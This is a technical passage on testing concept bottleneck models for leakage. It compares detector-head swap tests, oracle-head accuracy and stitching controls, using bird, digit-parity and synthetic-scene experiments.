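No swap causes a drop close to the collapse in the toy case. Most of the variation comes from detector 5, which scores between 66.3% and 67.5% with every head. Its own head works nearly as well as the others, since the other four detectors score about 71% with it, about 0.2 points less than with each other's heads. Matched accuracy alone would have shown that the fifth model was weaker, but not whether its detector or its head was responsible.

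Detector 5 also explains the large standard deviation. When it replaces another model's detector, the swap drop is 4.7 to 5.0 points. When another detector replaces it, the drop is −3.3 to −3.7 points, and retention reaches 105%. In the 12 of 20 swaps that don't involve detector 5, the drop ranges from −0.4 to 1.0 points, with a mean of 0.37 and a standard deviation of 0.40.

The 2.65 in 0.49 ± 2.65 includes differences in detector quality, which cancel out of the mean. The 20 swaps also aren't independent, since they come from only five models. Dividing 2.65 by the square root of 20 therefore doesn't give a valid standard error for the mean drop, and although the result, 0.59, is larger than the drop, it isn't good evidence that the drop might be zero.

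The pattern is clearer within each row. Every detector does best with its own head, beating each of the other four by 0.1 to 1.2 points. The standard deviation of these 20 differences is only 0.26. Of the 120 ways to assign the five heads to the five detectors, the actual pairing has the highest average accuracy. The probability of that would be 1 in 120 if it made no difference which head had trained with which detector.

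So the detectors and heads of these models probably did co-adapt, but only slightly. An advantage of 0.49 points amounts to about 28 of the 5,794 test images. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez conclude from the matrix that swap drops reflect the detector's strength, not its incompatibility with the head. They are right about the large individual drops, but not about the mean, where detector strength cancels out. Their practical conclusion, that a head transfers to another detector with almost no loss, still holds.

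Even the 0.49 points may not come from leakage. Suppose one detector consistently scores grey legs at 0.6 where the others give 0.9. Its head will adjust to those scores and do slightly worse with scores on a different scale, even if none of the scores contain extra information about the species.

The result also doesn't put an upper limit on leakage, because it reflects only the information that the models encode differently. All five detectors started from the same ImageNet weights, so they may have learned similar codes. Their concept agreement of 95.7% is far above the 82% or so that Saralajew and colleagues would expect from a detector that follows the visible evidence. All five are therefore probably using cues to the species, and these may well be the same cues.

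The strength of the concept supervision is also unclear, because it depends on whether Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez averaged the concept loss over the concepts, as common implementations do, or summed it. With averaging, λ = 1 gives each of the 112 concepts a weight of about 0.009, close to the 0.01 that Koh and colleagues used with a summed loss. With summing, the supervision would be about a hundred times as strong, and a small swap drop would be less surprising.

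### Comparison with oracle-head accuracy

Measuring oracle-head accuracy requires only one model. The user gives the trained head the true concept labels in place of the detector's scores and measures how often the head predicts the right class. This is in effect a swap test with a perfect replacement detector.

Koh and colleagues made this comparison on the knee x-rays by replacing all ten clinical concepts with their true values. This normally reduced the error in the arthritis grade. But in a joint model with λ = 0.01, which put much more weight on the grade than on the concepts, the error rose slightly because the head had learned to use scores that differed from the true values.

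*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* uses the same comparison to test for leakage, on the reasoning that a head that uses the concepts' meanings should be at least as accurate with the true values as with the model's own predictions. On the image collections CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, three types of model whose heads take yes-or-no concepts passed. With the true values, the accuracy of two of them on CIFAR-100 rose from 62% and 64% to 75%. A fourth type, which gets its concepts from a pretrained image-and-text model and gives the head continuous activations, became much less accurate.

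Although a fall in accuracy is good evidence of a problem, a rise is weak evidence against one, because a perfect detector removes every concept error, and the gain from that can hide a loss from incompatibility. On the bird data, accuracy rose by almost 29 points, from 70.7% to 99.5%, so a loss of a few points could easily go unnoticed. The swap test avoids this problem because the replacement detectors make as many errors, on average, as the originals.

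A better baseline for oracle-head accuracy is the accuracy of a head trained on the true concept labels. On the bird data, this could reach 100%, since no two species share all 112 labels, so the shortfall was only 0.5 points. But that test is easy, because species-level labels give the head only 200 different inputs, and 99.5% means it gets about one species wrong. When the concept set is incomplete, the baseline can be lower. In the three-number task of Mahinpei and colleagues, no head could get above 75% from the true values of the two remaining concepts, so an oracle-head accuracy of 75% would not indicate a fault in the head.

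The toy case shows where the two tests agree and where they differ. Oracle-head accuracy and concept agreement are those of the second model.

| First model | Second model | Swapped accuracy | Oracle-head accuracy | Concept agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| faithful | exchanges the concepts | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| faithful | inverts "grey legs" | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| exchanges the concepts | exchanges the concepts | 100% | 50% | 50% |
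| scores legs by the pond | scores legs by the pond | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If two models exchange the same concepts, they pass the swap test, but comparing their concept predictions with the true labels shows the exchange. Nothing in the table shows whether a model is relying on the pond instead of grey legs, because the two always appear together in the photographs.

One variant of oracle-head accuracy is designed to ignore exchanges. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* studies models that may be trained without concept labels, so their units have no names at first. The researchers found the ordering of the units that correlated best with the true concepts, put the true labels in that order, and gave them to the head. A model that exchanges grey legs and black wings would therefore get a perfect score. That is reasonable when the units have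 no names, but not when a user relies on the names.

One of their experiments shows how much oracle-head accuracy depends on the combinations of concepts in the test data. The task was to decide whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd, and the training data left out every pair with an even digit first and an odd digit second. A model trained with full concept labels had an oracle-head F1 score (where 1 is perfect) of 0.88 on the kinds of pairs it had trained on, but only 0.31 on the missing kind. The head had learned a rule that failed on combinations it hadn't seen. Swapping heads between such models might also miss this failure unless the test set included the missing pairs.

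### When to use each test

Oracle-head accuracy is the better choice when there is only one finished model and the test images have reliable concept labels. It takes minutes and compares the head directly with what the concept names mean. Unlike the swap test, it can also catch a relabelling that every training run shares.

The oracle-head test works best when the head takes probabilities or yes-or-no values. In the jointly trained bird models of Koh and colleagues, interventions worked better when the head took probabilities than when it took logits, and they suspected that the percentiles they had substituted for the logits were part of the reason. So low oracle-head accuracy in a model with a logit head might be due to the substituted values. The swap test needs no substituted values because it uses the scores that a real detector produced, although logits from different runs may still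 differ in scale.

The swap test is preferable when the test images have no concept labels or the labels aren't trusted, because it needs only class labels and the time to train several models. It is also better at detecting extra information in soft scores. Suppose two species differ only in leg colour, and the legs are often hidden. A joint model might learn to distinguish the species by scoring one 0.95 for black wings and the other 0.75. Replacing the scores with the true concept labels would not expose this code, because both species would get a 1 for black wings and the head would classify them correctly from the leg-colour labels. Scores from another run's detector, with a different code or none, would mislead the head on photographs where the legs are hidden, and swapped accuracy would fall.

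Running both tests, when possible, helps explain a low score on either one. If oracle-head accuracy is close to its baseline but swapped accuracy is low, the heads probably use the concepts as named but depend on details of their own detector's scores. If swapped accuracy is high but oracle-head accuracy is low, the models probably share an encoding that differs from the concept labels.

The trainable layer that Bansal and colleagues placed between networks could help explain a failed swap. They point out that the type of layer determines which differences the comparison ignores. A layer that can only reorder the scores would bring the exchanging detector in the toy case back to 100%, and one that can also replace a score s with 1 − s would do the same for the inverting detector. If either layer restores a real model's accuracy, the model's detector has separated the right properties and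 their names can be corrected. Otherwise, the two detectors differ in more than the names.

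## What happens when concept supervision is weakened

The bird models whose detectors and heads were almost interchangeable had a label for every concept in every image. Such labels are expensive, so researchers often have fewer of them or give them less weight in training. With no concept labels, or with zero weight on them, a model learns its concepts from the class labels alone. For small tasks, researchers can count the wrong solutions that such a model could learn.

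### Learning concepts without concept labels

*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* uses two maps to describe a model, α from the true concepts to the learned ones and β from the learned concepts to the label. α(c) is the detector's average output over all images whose true concepts are c. β(ĉ) is the head's output when it is given the exact concept values ĉ. The ideal model has α(c) = c and β = β*, where β* is the true rule that connects concepts to labels.

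A model has the "intended semantics" if

α(c) = ψ(P(c)) and β(ĉ) = β*(P⁻¹(ψ⁻¹(ĉ)))

Here P reorders the concepts, and ψ recodes the values of each concept reversibly, for example by exchanging 0 and 1. The head undoes both changes and then applies the true rule. The researchers call a model a joint reasoning shortcut if it predicts the training labels as well as possible but lacks the intended semantics. Its detector, its head or both can be wrong. In 2023, *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* had already characterised the simpler reasoning shortcuts that arise when the rule is given and the model has to learn only the detector.

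Suppose a model sees two handwritten digits from 0 to 3, uses the same detector for both, and has to decide whether their sum is odd. If the detector reads 0 and 2 as "0" and reads 1 and 3 as "1", it never outputs "2" or "3". The model can still reach 100% label accuracy, because the answer depends only on whether each digit is even or odd.

If the rule is fixed, the detector must either preserve or flip the parity of every digit. Each of the four digits then has two possible names, which gives 2⁴ = 16 detectors that preserve parity and 16 that flip it. A model could also read the two images in reverse order, which doubles the 32 solutions to 64. One of these is correct, and the other 63 are shortcuts.

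If the model also learns the rule, the detector only has to avoid giving an even digit and an odd digit the same name. A direct count then gives 110,592 joint shortcuts, but this exaggerates the difference because most of them differ only in the head's answers to pairs of names that the detector never outputs. A detector that uses only two names produces 4 of the 16 possible pairs, which leaves 4,096 possible combinations of answers to the other 12. Without these duplicates, 120 joint shortcuts remain.

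The paper's main text attributes the figures of 64 and about 100,000 to digits from 0 to 4, but they fit the four digits from 0 to 3. The counts for 0 to 4 are 359 and about 116 million, which match the next row of the table in the preprint's appendix.

We can't tell from the number of shortcuts how likely training is to find one. To test that, the researchers trained concept bottleneck models on four tasks without concept labels. Before scoring the learned concepts, they reordered them to match the true ones, so concepts learned under swapped names did not lower the scores.

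| Task | Label F1 | Concept F1 | Oracle-head F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Parity of the sum | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Rendered scenes with 2 to 4 objects | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Driving scenes | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.42 |

On the parity task, the detector merged most of the ten digits. The researchers attribute this to simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple functions first. Separating even digits from odd ones is simpler than recognising all ten. The result on the driving task is weaker evidence of shortcuts, because that model also made many label errors.

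### When class labels are enough

With no concept labels, the model that predicted the sum itself still recovered the digits almost perfectly. This is possible because the task has no joint shortcuts. If the detector gave 3 and 5 the same name, the head would receive the same input for 3 + 3 and 5 + 5, so it couldn't output both 6 and 10. The same argument applies to any two digits, so each digit needs its own name. Because the training data contain every pair of digits, they then determine the head's output for every pair of names.

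The researchers prove a general version of this result, an identifiability theorem. It has three assumptions:

1. The input determines the true concepts.
2. The true concepts determine the label.
3. The head satisfies "extremality". If two concept vectors lead to different labels, the head is always less certain about a mixture of the two than about whichever vector it is more certain about.

A shortcut is deterministic if α and β each give one definite output for every input. If a task has no deterministic joint shortcuts, then under the three assumptions, every model that predicts the labels as well as possible has the intended semantics. This is useful because the deterministic shortcuts of a small task can be counted, while there are infinitely many models that output probabilities.

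The first two assumptions often fail on real data, where body parts can be hidden and concept sets are usually incomplete.

Extremality matters because it stops a detector from using soft scores to send extra signals to the head. Suppose a head gives three classes totals of 10, 0 and 9 for one concept vector and 0, 10 and 9 for another. After conversion to probabilities, class 1 gets 73% for the first vector and class 2 gets 73% for the second. For an equal mixture of the two vectors, the totals are 5, 5 and 9, and class 3 gets 96%. The detector can therefore signal class 3 by outputting an equal mixture of two concept vectors that stand for other classes. The preprint shows that a linear head with the usual conversion to probabilities can violate extremality, and that the condition becomes relevant to such heads when they are nearly certain about every pure concept vector.

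Another experiment in the appendix shows that the absence of shortcuts is not enough in practice to ensure that a model learns the right concepts. The model that recovered the digits well was trained with an extra loss term that encouraged the detector to use all ten names about equally often. When the researchers removed this term, concept F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.74 and oracle-head F1 fell from 1.00 to 0.37, but label F1 stayed at 0.98, so the change would not be visible from the label score alone. This result is consistent with the theorem, because the head may violate extremality and the label predictions were not quite perfect.

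Even when the theorem applies, a model can label every 3 as "7", because the intended semantics allow renaming. The problem is different in systems with explicit rules about the concepts, and Takemura (2026) studies when such rules leave only the intended mapping and how much computation this requires.

### Labels for some concepts, or for all of them

A few concept labels may rule out surprisingly few shortcuts. The researchers tested this on a biased version of the parity task, which used digits from 0 to 9 but had no training pairs with an even digit before an odd one. When they supplied concept labels for only two of the ten digits, label F1 was 0.99, but concept accuracy was about 22%, the same as with no concept labels.

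The choice of digits could explain this. In the researchers' experiments with increasing numbers of concept labels, the first two digits to receive labels were 3 and 4. If they used the same two here, a detector could label every odd digit "3" and every even digit "4". Its output would match all the concept labels it was given and would be enough for the head to compute parity. It would identify two digits in ten correctly, or about 20% of images. Labels for two odd digits would at least have forced the detector to distinguish those two.

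The biased task also shows a problem that full concept labels do not solve. After training, the researchers tested the models on the missing pairs, all of which have an odd sum. Some models received concept labels, and some received rule supervision, which trains the head to predict the label from the true digits.

| Concept labels | Rule supervision | Label F1, familiar pairs | Label F1, missing pairs |
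|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| none | full | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| full | none | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| full | full | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Without concept labels, the models got almost every missing pair wrong. The researchers describe a shortcut that would produce these errors. The detector outputs 1 for an odd digit and 0 for an even one, and the head subtracts the second value from the first. The difference is 1 for an odd digit followed by an even one and 0 for two digits of the same parity, so every training answer is correct. For an even digit followed by an odd one, the difference is −1, a value that never occurs in training.

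Full concept labels determine what the digits mean, but not the rule the head must learn. The head in these experiments had separate weights for each combination of two digits, and training contained no example of a 2 followed by a 3, so even perfect digit detection doesn't determine the head's answer for that pair. Rule supervision alone also failed, because a head that applies the rule correctly to the true digits is of little use when the detector outputs something else.

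The combination worked much better, but the head remained unreliable. When it received the true digits of the missing pairs, its average F1 was only 0.69, with a standard deviation of 0.27 across runs. It did better with the detector's scores, perhaps because it had adjusted to them.

### Lowering λ on artificial scenes

Even when every concept is labelled, the labels can have little influence on joint training, because λ sets the weight of the concept loss. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez lowered λ in steps and applied the swap test at each value. They used artificial images, each containing one shape described by ten yes-or-no concepts: circle, square, triangle, red, blue, green, small, large, on the left and on the right.

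The researchers defined four tasks on these images, each with five classes, and ran the sweep on a task that depends only on shape and colour. They trained five models at each value of λ, with the same architecture as on the birds. The results for ordinary joint training, in percent, were:

| λ | Matched accuracy | Swapped accuracy | Concept agreement | Oracle-head accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
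| 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 100.0 |
| 0.1 | 100.0 | 26.1 | 56.6 | 33.8 |
| 0.01 | 99.6 | 20.5 | 51.6 | 23.3 |

Matched accuracy hardly changes, while the other three measures collapse. Most of the collapse happens between λ = 1 and λ = 0.1, but three values of λ are too few to tell whether it is sudden or gradual.

Every scene has exactly four true concepts out of ten, one each for shape, colour, size and position, so a detector that always answers "absent" would reach 60% agreement. The detectors trained with λ = 0.1 and 0.01 did worse than that on average. Guessing the label would give 20% accuracy if the five classes were equally common, but the nine combinations of shape and colour don't divide evenly into five classes, so the largest class may make up somewhat more than 20% of scenes.

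The detectors may still have recognised the concepts despite an agreement of 51.6%, because concept agreement alone can't distinguish a detector that guesses from one whose concept names are scrambled. If a detector recognises all ten concepts perfectly but has their names in a random order, it reports four concepts as present in each scene, of which on average 4 × 4/10 = 1.6 really are. It misses 2.4 present concepts and falsely reports 2.4 absent ones, so it is right about 5.2 of the ten, or 52%. Inverting a random half of the concepts, so that present is reported as absent and vice versa, would give 50%.

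Swapped accuracy also suggests that most of the detectors separated the classes well and encoded them differently. At λ = 0.01, accuracy across the 20 swapped pairs had a standard deviation of 24.5 points. If the detectors' scores contained no information about the class, every pair's accuracy would be close to 20%. If each detector gave the five classes clearly different scores, but another model's head assigned those scores to the classes in a random order, accuracy would average 20% with a standard deviation of 20 points, because the number of items that a random reordering leaves in place has a mean and variance of 1. The observed figures are close to this second case.

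The damage probably extends to concepts unrelated to the task. If the four units for size and position had been correct at λ = 0.01, the six for shape and colour would have had to match the truth only 19% of the time to bring the average down to 51.6%. Even with their names shuffled, those six would match about 56% of the time. So the models' outputs for size or position were almost certainly wrong in some cases too, perhaps because training on the label loss had made those units encode the class.

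Oracle-head accuracy fell to 23.3%, close to guessing. A user who corrected every concept in one of these nearly perfect classifiers would therefore reduce its accuracy to about that level.

### Why training settles on the wrong code

The collapse is surprising because accurate concepts are enough to solve this task. The models trained with λ = 1 had nearly perfect concepts and classified every image correctly with a linear head, so the same solution was available at λ = 0.01. This differs from the example of two species with identical concepts, where hidden class information reduced the label loss in a way that accurate concepts could not.

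That solution would also have had a lower joint loss. A concept on the wrong side of the 0.5 threshold adds at least ln 2, or 0.69, to the concept loss. With 48.4% of concepts wrong, the average loss per concept is at least 0.34. Multiplied by λ = 0.01, this adds at least 0.003 to the joint loss if the software averages over concepts, or 0.03 if it sums over all ten. Accurate concepts would remove most of this without increasing the label loss much, so training had stopped at a suboptimal solution.

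Suppose, for example, that two classes, red shapes and blue shapes, are equally common, and the head can distinguish them only by the "red" unit. Early in training, the detector happens to learn an inverted code, scoring red shapes 0.05 and blue shapes 0.95. The head has learned to undo the inversion, so the label loss is close to zero, but the concept loss for this unit is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0.

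To correct the inversion, the detector has to raise the score for red shapes above the score for blue ones. On the way, the two scores must be equal at some point. The concept loss there is at least 0.69, and so is the label loss, because the head can do no better than chance. The joint loss is therefore at least 0.69 + 0.69λ, compared with 3.0λ at the start. If λ is below 0.3, the joint loss has to rise before it can fall, and a training method that never increases the loss will never correct the unit.

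A milder inversion can persist at a higher λ. With scores of 0.45 and 0.55 and a large weight in the head, the concept loss is only 0.80, and the barrier remains until λ reaches about 6.6. Real training is noisier, and a model can spread class information over several units, so these thresholds don't predict where a particular model will fail. But the example shows why λ can matter even when a faithful model would minimise both losses.

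It also suggests that training order matters. If the detector learns the concepts before the label loss is added, it has no inverted code to undo. In the digit experiments with concept labels, the researchers trained only on the concepts for the first epochs because they found the concepts and the label hard to learn at the same time.

### Raising λ

If a low λ lets class information into the scores, raising λ is an obvious response. On the artificial scenes, λ = 1 was enough to make the detectors and heads fully interchangeable.

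Some leakage can remain even when λ is very high, because joint training then approaches sequential training, which also leaks. A high λ reduces the label loss's influence on the detector, but it doesn't remove information that the detector picks up while learning the concepts.

A very high λ could also reduce label accuracy. It multiplies the concept loss by a large number, so that loss dominates the changes to the detector, and small concept errors outweigh large label errors.

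Adjusting λ is unlikely to be enough to prevent leakage in concept embedding models. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* found severe leakage in them and in closely related models, regardless of the training settings. This fits their design, since the concept loss leaves much of each concept's vector unconstrained.

### Why the same λ means different things

The same λ can mean different things in different papers, so it does not follow that λ = 1 is safe and λ = 0.1 is not. One reason is that the concept loss can be summed or averaged, and Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez do not specify which they did. The table shows the weight each concept would get under each convention. Koh and colleagues summed the loss, so only that convention applies to them.

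| Experiment | λ | Weight per concept if summed | Weight per concept if averaged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, Koh and colleagues | 0.01 | 0.01 | – | 3.1% concept error |
| Birds, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez | 1 | 1 | 0.009 | 70.2% swapped accuracy (70.7% matched) |
| Artificial scenes | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 100% swapped accuracy |
| Artificial scenes | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 26.1% swapped accuracy |
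| Artificial scenes | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 20.5% swapped accuracy |

The convention can't explain all the differences, because under either one, the same weight per concept gave very different results on the two data sets. If Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez averaged the loss, each concept had a weight of about 0.01 both in their bird models, which passed the swap test, and in the scene models with λ = 0.1, which failed it. If they summed the loss, each concept in the scene models with λ = 0.01 had the same weight as in Koh and colleagues' bird models, but the concept error was 48.4% on the scenes and 3.1% on the birds.

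The tasks probably account for much of this. On the birds, a detector that recognises the species can predict all 112 concept labels. On the scenes, the class determines much less about the concepts. Specifying one of the 36 combinations of shape, colour, size and position takes about 5.2 bits if they are equally common, while a label with five classes carries at most 2.3 bits. The scene labels are also easy to predict, so a model may learn a code that works before the concept loss has had much effect. This explanation is plausible but untested, since the researchers ran the sweep only on the scenes.

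The type of score should matter too, because it changes how hard the label loss pulls on the detector. Let z be the logit of a concept and s the corresponding probability. The concept loss contributes λ(s − c) to the derivative with respect to z, whichever type of score the head receives. If the head takes logits, the label loss contributes

Σₘ (pₘ − yₘ) wₘⱼ

If the head takes probabilities, the same sum is multiplied by s(1 − s), which is at most 0.25 and is 0.0475 for a score of 0.95. At that score, with the same head weights, the gradient of the label loss with respect to the logit is about 21 times as large when the head takes logits as when it takes probabilities. The actual difference is probably smaller, because logits cover a wider range than probabilities and the head can use smaller weights.

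A value of λ that worked in one paper is therefore only a starting point for another task. It is safer to train a few models at each of several values, spaced by a factor of three or ten, and find where swapped accuracy, oracle-head accuracy and concept agreement begin to fall. That point can't be found from matched accuracy, which stayed above 99% throughout on the artificial scenes.

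## When the swap test gives the wrong answer

The swap test can reveal hidden class information only if separate training runs encode it differently. If they encode it the same way, the models can pass even though their concepts are unfaithful. Models can also fail even though their detectors recognise all the right properties, for example because one detector gives lower scores than another.

### Bird models with the same hidden code

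Cunningham, in *Distilled Representations Research Agenda*, planned to remove hidden information by exploiting such differences between runs. The plan worked in a toy experiment with autoencoders, in which an encoder compressed each string of binary digits into half as many numbers and a decoder reconstructed the string. A loss term pushed these numbers towards the digits in the first half of the string, so the encoder hid the second half in small deviations from those digits.

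Cunningham trained eight of these pairs, froze the decoders and trained a new encoder that had to work with a randomly chosen decoder in each batch. The new encoder could transmit the first half of the string but almost nothing of the second, because the decoders relied on different codes. But Cunningham warned that separate models might sometimes learn the same hidden code.

In April 2023, Cunningham reported convergence of this kind in jointly trained concept bottleneck models for the CUB birds. All the models started from the same Inception-v3 network, pretrained on ImageNet, and only the concept layers and the head were newly initialized. One model's head worked well on the other model's concept scores, although the two had never trained together. When Cunningham gave each head the other model's scores half the time, the loss and accuracy curves barely changed.

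But the heads did not use the concepts as named. Their accuracy collapsed when Cunningham replaced the scores with concept labels, averaged over training photographs to reduce noise:

| Training scheme | Label accuracy | Accuracy with concept labels supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | about 70% | about 15% |
| Sequential | about 40% | about 30% |
| Independent | near 0% | 40–50% |

The independent heads learned from concept labels, so their 40–50% is a reasonable baseline for the last column, although they overfitted those labels so badly that they were useless with a detector's scores. The joint heads reached only about a third of that baseline. The joint models would have passed a swap test, but their oracle-head accuracy revealed the problem.

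### How far the shared code extends

Cunningham varied the training to see when the heads would stop being interchangeable. One variation added dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, to one of the two models. Swapped accuracy then fell clearly below matched accuracy but stayed far above a sequential model's accuracy, so the two models still encoded most of the extra information in the same way.

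Changing the concept-supervision weight λ had a larger effect. Heads did best with detectors trained at a similar λ, and accuracy fell smoothly as the difference between the two values grew. Two detectors trained at very different values could each contain extra class information that the other's head could not use. The results were fairly stable between λ = 2 and λ = 5, and possibly changed suddenly between 0.5 and 1.

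The shared code also disappeared when Cunningham trained two Inception-v3 networks from scratch, which suggests that the convergence came largely from the pretrained network. But the networks trained from scratch were much less accurate, so their codes may have differed because they had learned the task badly.

Interchangeable scores still differed. Cunningham trained a small network to tell which of two detectors had produced a set of scores. It was right 82% of the time with the same λ and no dropout, and 98% of the time with dropout in both models, compared with 50% for guessing. A head trained on scores from two detectors could therefore learn to tell them apart and treat their scores differently. This may be why training on mixed pairs did not make the heads any better at using the concept labels.

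### Why separate runs can agree

The label loss may explain the agreement. Suppose annotators marked grey legs in 80% of the photographs of species A and 20% of those of species B. If the detector's scores are roughly accurate, the head will learn a positive weight from grey legs to species A. The label loss then raises the grey-legs score on photographs of A and lowers it on photographs of B, whether or not the legs are visible. This happens in every run, so another model's head can use the exaggerated scores too.

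If grey legs were equally common in both species, their frequency would not favor one sign for the head's weight, and two runs could easily end up with opposite codes.

This explanation fits one of Cunningham's more surprising results. A sequential model's head predicted species better from a joint detector's scores than from its own detector's scores, even though it had never trained on the joint detector's scores. Joint training could apparently add class information by changing when the detector reports each concept, without changing what the concept implies for the head. Freezing a sequential head while retraining the detector would therefore not prevent leakage.

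The choice of concepts may also lead separate runs to learn the same code. Joint detectors differed most from sequential ones on low-entropy concepts, which are nearly always absent or nearly always present. These concepts normally give the head little information, so their detectors' outputs have room to carry other information, and the same concepts have low entropy in every run. However, the strength of the relationship between entropy and detector differences varied a lot between models.

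A shared pretrained network doesn't always produce a shared code. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez also started every detector from the same ImageNet weights, but at low λ their models of artificial scenes encoded the classes differently from one another. This is probably because a weak concept loss does little to make each unit represent the concept it is named after. With stronger supervision, the scores stay close enough to the concepts that the label loss pushes them in the same direction in each run. The swap test may therefore work best on badly scrambled concepts and miss subtler leakage in models whose concept scores are mostly accurate.

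### What the small drop on the bird data can show

Cunningham kept the separate concept labels for each photograph, whereas the 2026 swap test used species-level labels.

Whether the labels are per-image or species-level affects what a small swap drop means. A detector that recognises the species and outputs its typical attributes will differ from the per-image labels whenever a bird looks unusual or an attribute is hidden, but it will match the species-level labels. Species-level labels also give every detector the same code to learn, a table of 200 species by 112 concepts.

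Suppose one detector recognises crows by the beak and another by the silhouette. Both can output the crow's row of the table, including its leg colour, without using the legs, so either detector will work with either head. The drop of about half a point in the 2026 test therefore mainly shows that the five detectors had learned the table about equally well. It is very weak evidence about whether the "grey legs" score depends on the legs.

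Repeating the test with per-image labels would remove this reason for agreement. But Cunningham's models used per-image labels and still shared a code, so a small drop would not establish faithfulness there either.

### False alarms and how to check for them

A large swap drop shows that a detector and a head don't work together, but not why. Relabelled concepts, differently scaled scores and a weak detector can each cause a large drop. Three controls can help separate these causes. They follow from how the test works and do not yet have a track record on concept bottleneck models.

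Matching the concepts across models controls for relabelling. This involves computing the correlation between every unit of one detector and every unit of the other on validation images, then choosing the one-to-one pairing with the largest total absolute correlation. If a matched pair has a negative correlation, one of its units also needs to be inverted. In the toy case with grey legs and black wings, the matching would reveal that one detector had exchanged the two concepts, because the correlation would be 1 between units with different names and 0 between units with the same name.

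Choosing the pairing by correlation is better than searching for the one with the highest label accuracy, because even ten concepts have about 3.7 billion combinations of order and inversion, and some could do well by luck. Matching also becomes unreliable when concepts nearly coincide, as black wings and black plumage often do.

If the match succeeds, the detector has separated the right properties. The model may then have the intended semantics, but its concept names are still wrong.

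The swap test also needs a control for differences in scale between detectors. Suppose a head was trained on scores of 0.95 for grey legs and 0.05 for other legs, while a new detector gives 0.4 and 0.05. The new detector separates the two cases perfectly, but a head with its boundary at 0.5 would treat every bird as lacking grey legs. In the toy case, swapped accuracy would fall to 50%. Multiplying the new detector's logits by 2.3 and adding 3.9 would turn its scores into about 0.95 and 0.05 and restore the lost accuracy.

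This kind of recalibration needs only two numbers per concept. If the multiplier must be positive, recalibration preserves the order of the scores, so it can't repair an inverted concept or reverse a hidden code. But it can make two models with the same hidden code compatible if they differ only in the size of the gap between species, so a successful recalibration rules out lost information but not leakage.

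*SpurAudio* (2026), a benchmark for classifying sounds from a few examples, reports a related case outside concept bottleneck models. Combining a network trained to produce normalised features with a head designed for unnormalised ones lowered accuracy slightly. Another combination, with a head that compared only the directions of the features, raised accuracy substantially, although the network had not been trained for such a head. The paper attributes both changes partly to how much the combination relied on shortcuts, so a scale mismatch can change which information the head uses as well as how well it works.

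The most permissive control is to refit the head, which means training a new head on the new detector's scores while keeping the detector fixed. If accuracy recovers, the scores still contained the class information, but the old head could not use it. If accuracy stays low, the detector probably lost the information. For example, the weak detector in the 2026 bird test scored about 67% even with its own head, so refitting would probably not raise it to the others' level.

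The table shows what to expect if only one cause is present. "Recovers" means that accuracy returns to about its level before the swap.

| Cause of the drop | Reorder and invert | Recalibrate | Refit the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelled concepts | recovers | stays low | recovers |
| Different scales | stays low | recovers | recovers |
| Different hidden codes | stays low | stays low | recovers |
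| Weak detector | stays low | stays low | stays low |

Real models can have several of these problems at once, so it makes sense to match the concepts first, then recalibrate the matched scores, and refit the head last.

For jointly trained models, the result of refitting is often predictable because the detector's own head has already trained on the detector's scores. A new head of the same kind should reach roughly the matched accuracy. On the artificial scenes with the lowest λ, that would be close to 100%, even though the concepts were badly scrambled. Successful refitting therefore doesn't show whether the concepts are faithful.

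### What a fitted layer can hide

Model stitching usually keeps both half-networks fixed and fits only the small layer between them. A linear layer can reorder, invert, rescale and mix concepts. With 112 concepts, it has 12,656 parameters, compared with 224 for recalibrating each concept separately.

Because of this flexibility, high accuracy after stitching can come from what the fitted layer learned. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found an early sign of this in *Model Stitching*, when they connected small image networks at different depths. Late layers of one network worked well with much earlier layers of another, although most researchers expect such distant layers to represent different information. Hernandez and colleagues suggested that the fitted layer might be producing unusual activations that happened to trigger the right answers, but their numerical checks were inconclusive.

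Better evidence came from Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*. They compared two ways to fit the layer. Task-loss matching adjusts it until the stitched network predicts the right labels. Direct matching ignores the labels and minimises the average distance

‖T(a(x)) − b(x)‖

where a(x) is the output of the first half-network, b(x) is what the second half would normally receive, and T is the fitted layer.

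One of their checks tested whether each layer of a network was more similar to itself than to any other layer. Direct matching gave the right answer every time. Task-loss matching did so for only 64% of layers in a convolutional network and 24% in a vision transformer, even though it started from the directly matched solution. Separate detectors could often completely distinguish the activations it produced from normal ones. Fitting the translation layer on labels had made its translation less faithful because unusual activations gave better label accuracy.

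Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, showed that stitching can succeed even when the two halves share no relevant information. They trained one network to recognise handwritten digits in greyscale and another to classify plain patches of colour. They then fitted a layer that passed the colour network's activations to the upper half of the digit network. The combined network classified colours with 100% accuracy, although the images contained no digits and the upper half had learned only from shapes.

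Smith and colleagues also replaced the first network with artificial noise. For each class, they drew one random vector and made thousands of noisy copies of it. After fitting, the upper layers of a network trained on ImageNet classified these copies with up to 100% accuracy, although stitching at the earliest layers failed. Accuracy fell when they added enough noise to make the clusters overlap. They think stitching mostly requires well-separated clusters, whatever information produced them. Smith and Marcu (2024), in *Comparing Apples and Oranges*, had already argued that two networks can make the same predictions from very different information.

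In their experiment most relevant to concept names, Smith and colleagues cut one digit classifier in two and trained a layer between the halves with every label shifted by one, so that an image of a 7 counted as an 8. The layer learned the shift, especially when it was near the end of the network. A similar layer in a concept bottleneck model could undo a swap of "grey legs" and "black wings" and hide the fault that a direct swap would find.

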